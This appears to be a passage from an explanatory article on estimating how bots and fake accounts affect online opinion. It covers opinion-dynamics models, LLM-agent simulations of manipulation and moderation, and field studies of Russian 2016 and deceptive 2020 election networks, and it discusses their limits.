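Putting the second equation into the first gives a = a/4 + 1/2, so Ana settles at 2/3 and Ben at 1/3. Without Finn, Ana would copy Ben, Ben would keep moving towards Chloe, and both would settle at 0. Finn therefore moves Ben by 1/3 even though Ben doesn't follow Finn.

A bot can gain influence by posting more often. If Finn posts three times as often as Ben and Ana gives every post equal weight, Ana's opinion settles at 6/7 and Ben's at 3/7.

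Finn has so much influence partly because Ana and Ben have no convictions of their own. The Friedkin–Johnsen model lets people hold on to some of their initial opinion. If Ana and Ben both start at 0 and give that starting point half the weight, the equations become

a = (b + 1) / 4 and b = a / 4

Ana then settles at 4/15 and Ben at 1/15. Finn's average effect on them falls from 0.5 to 0.17, although the bot and the network have not changed. Any estimate from such a model therefore depends heavily on the assumption about how firmly people hold their views.

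### Bots in three political debates

Harmonic influence centrality measures how much a stubborn account, one whose opinion never changes, can move everyone else. To calculate it, researchers set that account's opinion to 1 and every other stubborn account's to 0, then average the opinions at which the remaining users settle. For the stubborn account Finn, the two remaining users settle at 2/3 and 1/3, so Finn's centrality is (2/3 + 1/3) / 2 = 1/2.

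Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, extended this measure to groups of bots and used the stubborn accounts' actual opinions. For a set of bots S, their version is

Δ(S) = average of ( θ(i) − θ′(i) ) over all non-stubborn users *i*

where θ(i) is the opinion at which user *i* settles with the bots present, and θ′(i) is the opinion without them.

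The researchers applied it to three Twitter debates. They estimated opinions with a neural network trained on tweets from people whose profile descriptions clearly favoured one side. They treated users with very extreme opinions as stubborn, along with the bots.

| Debate | Users | Accounts identified as bots | Calculated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 US presidential debate | 77,563 | 396 (0.5%) | Large shift against Donald Trump |
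| Brexit | 104,755 | 5,854 (5.6%) | Almost none |
| Yellow Vests protests in France | 40,456 | 4,874 (12.0%) | Large shift towards the protesters |

The number of bots on each side was a poor predictor of their effect in the US debate. There were 260 strongly pro-Trump bots and 136 strongly anti-Trump bots, but the anti-Trump bots posted more, with a median of 475 tweets compared with 318. When the researchers gave every user the same posting rate, the bots' effect became a very slight shift towards Trump.

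These are calculations of what would happen if opinions followed the model, not observations of users changing their minds. The model's predictions correlated fairly well with the opinions in people's tweets for Brexit and the Yellow Vests (0.78), but less well for the US debate (0.43). But people tend to follow others who already agree with them, so a model that averages neighbours' opinions could predict their views well even if nobody influenced anyone.

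Some of the accounts labelled as bots may also have belonged to people. The typical Yellow Vests "bot" posted about 18 to 37 tweets on the subject in three months, which a keen protester could easily write. If many of these accounts belonged to protesters, the calculated shift partly measures the influence of ordinary activists.

### Language models in place of users

An averaging model treats a polite argument and an insult the same way if they express the same opinion. Some researchers now use large language models to simulate the users instead. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026), each agent has an opinion from −1 to 1, a level of activity and a level of stubbornness. At each step, one agent writes a short post, and the agents it can influence read the post and report their new opinions.

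The attacker wanted to drive opinions apart. The researchers measured this as polarisation, the variance of all the agents' opinions. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if half the agents are at −1 and half at 1.

In one simulation, two, four or six agents were turned into manipulators by moving each to the extreme of the side it already favoured and making it more active and stubborn. Even these small groups noticeably increased polarisation, and the larger ones increased it more. Spreading the manipulators across large, moderate communities worked better than choosing the agents with the most links. Manipulators whose opinions could still change had much less effect.

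However, the manipulators were existing members of the network and kept all their links. The simulation is therefore closer to an attack with hijacked accounts than to one with new fake accounts, which would first have to persuade people to follow them.

The researchers also tested whether moderators could reduce the damage. Neutral moderators always argued for the middle, while contrarian moderators opposed whichever view was dominant around them. Contrarians generally helped more than neutral moderators in highly polarised networks under attack, but without an attack they could increase polarisation by exposing moderate agents to extreme views.

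Other defences changed the whole network. The researchers added neutral or random older posts to feeds, created new links between agents, and had agents ignore half the posts from those with extreme views. They also made all the agents more active, which had a notable effect because the manipulators no longer dominated the discussion. These measures generally reduced polarisation, but not to the level seen without manipulators.

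A later paper, *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons for caution about all such simulations. Adding a dismissive sentence to a post reduced agents' average movement towards its writer from 0.23 to 0.06, a difference that an averaging model would miss. But after reading an opposing view, agents moved further towards their own side 27% of the time with one language model and 40% with another. Two of the three language models also tended to drift, each in a different direction. Some of the polarisation in a simulation may therefore come from the choice of language model.

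The same study found that recommendations increased polarisation even without manipulators, from 0.64 to about 0.69–0.76, partly because agents with recommendations read more posts. When the researchers compared agents that had read the same number of posts, the increase was only 0.04 to 0.08.

Language-model agents can help researchers compare defences and choose which features of a network or message to test on people, but they can't replace voters in estimating how many people a campaign would persuade. In both studies the agents had to report an opinion after every post they received, whereas a person can scroll past. The agents also had no family, job or news source outside the simulation to influence them.

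### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The best-known field evidence concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts during the 2016 US election. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times that year and collected the posts in their timelines to compare changes in each person's views with the number of Russian posts that person could have seen.

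The researchers estimate that about 32 million Americans had at least one of the campaign's posts in their timelines in the eight months before the election, but 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who probably already supported Trump.

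In the last month, respondents had an average of four Russian posts a day in their timelines, compared with 106 from national news outlets and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian posts reached them through retweets by ordinary accounts. This differs from SimSoM's basic set-up, in which fake accounts gain followers evenly across the network. It looks more like the version in which fake accounts concentrate on one political group.

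Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in their ideology, or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. The estimates averaged about 0.05 standard deviations, and for 17 of 18 outcomes they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Exposure was associated with a drop of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a drop of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

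This is good evidence against a large direct effect but weaker evidence against a small one, because the top of that interval is about equal to Trump's 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin. But a rise of that size is at the edge of what the data allow, and Hillary Clinton would also have needed to win several other states. Well-targeted political advertising has very small effects, so it would be surprising if scattered posts from fake accounts had much larger ones.

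The study has other limits. One percent of the sample is only 15 people, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of heavy exposure. People weren't randomly assigned to see Russian posts, so other differences between them could hide or imitate an effect. They also may not have read the posts that appeared in their timelines. The study covered only Twitter, and it can't show how the same posts would affect undecided voters if more of them saw the posts.

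Even *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which warns about much more capable campaigns, reports that field experiments have found at most modest shifts in attitudes.

### Who saw fake accounts in 2020

A later study, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), had better data on what people saw because it used Meta's own records of views. It covered 49 deceptive networks over about eight months. Thirteen were influence operations, and the other 36 used political content mainly to make money.

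The networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook (15% of active adult users in the US) and 3 million on Instagram (2%). Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, and their posts spread largely because real users reshared them. One group in Kosovo had only six fake accounts and a hijacked comedy page, but users outside the group reshared its posts hundreds of thousands of times.

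As in 2016, most views came from a few people. On Facebook, 1% of active users accounted for 55% of the views of these posts. Among study participants who saw any of the posts in the 41 days before the election, the posts made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook, and 3% at the 99th percentile.

These numbers cover only networks that Meta caught and whose data it had kept, so the true reach was probably higher. Some of the researchers were Meta employees. The study also compared exposure with people's political knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, but the researchers caution against treating those relationships as causal, according to the summary of the same title by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about reach than about persuasion.

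Removing fake accounts may be only part of the solution. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?*, co-author Jennifer Pan argues that researchers also need to find out why some real users share these posts. People might stop sharing them if they knew the poster was trying to make money from them.

### Effects that individual comparisons miss

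Eady and colleagues compared people who had more Russian posts in their timelines with people who had fewer. That method can miss anything that affects both groups. If a campaign led to news coverage that lowered everyone's trust in elections by three points, the comparison would give an effect of zero because trust would fall equally in both groups.

Journalists could produce such an effect by quoting a fake account as an ordinary voter or reporting that a false claim is popular. Their readers might never see the original post. In Eady and colleagues' data, a tweet linking to such an article would count as a post from the news media, not as exposure to the Russian campaign. The Iranian accounts that Meta removed in 2026 contacted news outlets without success, but an operation needs to fool only one widely read reporter.

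Fake accounts can also change which posts people see without changing anyone's mind. A false post that takes one of the 15 places in a SimSoM feed pushes out a better one, even if the reader doesn't believe it. Counting likes and reshares can underestimate this effect, because in SimSoM about ten times as many users saw a post as reshared it.

Effects on trust may be even harder to measure. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a review of such operations, argues that they threaten public trust in political institutions and leaders. Eady and colleagues note that a foreign campaign may succeed by provoking a reaction within the target country. Someone who hears that bots are everywhere might dismiss real opponents as fake or doubt a fair election result, even without having seen any of the campaign's posts.

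A null result on individual attitudes neither rules out these possibilities nor shows that they happened. Researchers would need to test them directly, for instance by tracing how often news reports quote accounts that platforms later remove, or by telling some survey participants about an influence campaign and comparing their trust in elections with that of participants who weren't told. If publicity reduces trust, a platform that announces how many fake accounts it has removed should also say how many real people saw those accounts' posts.
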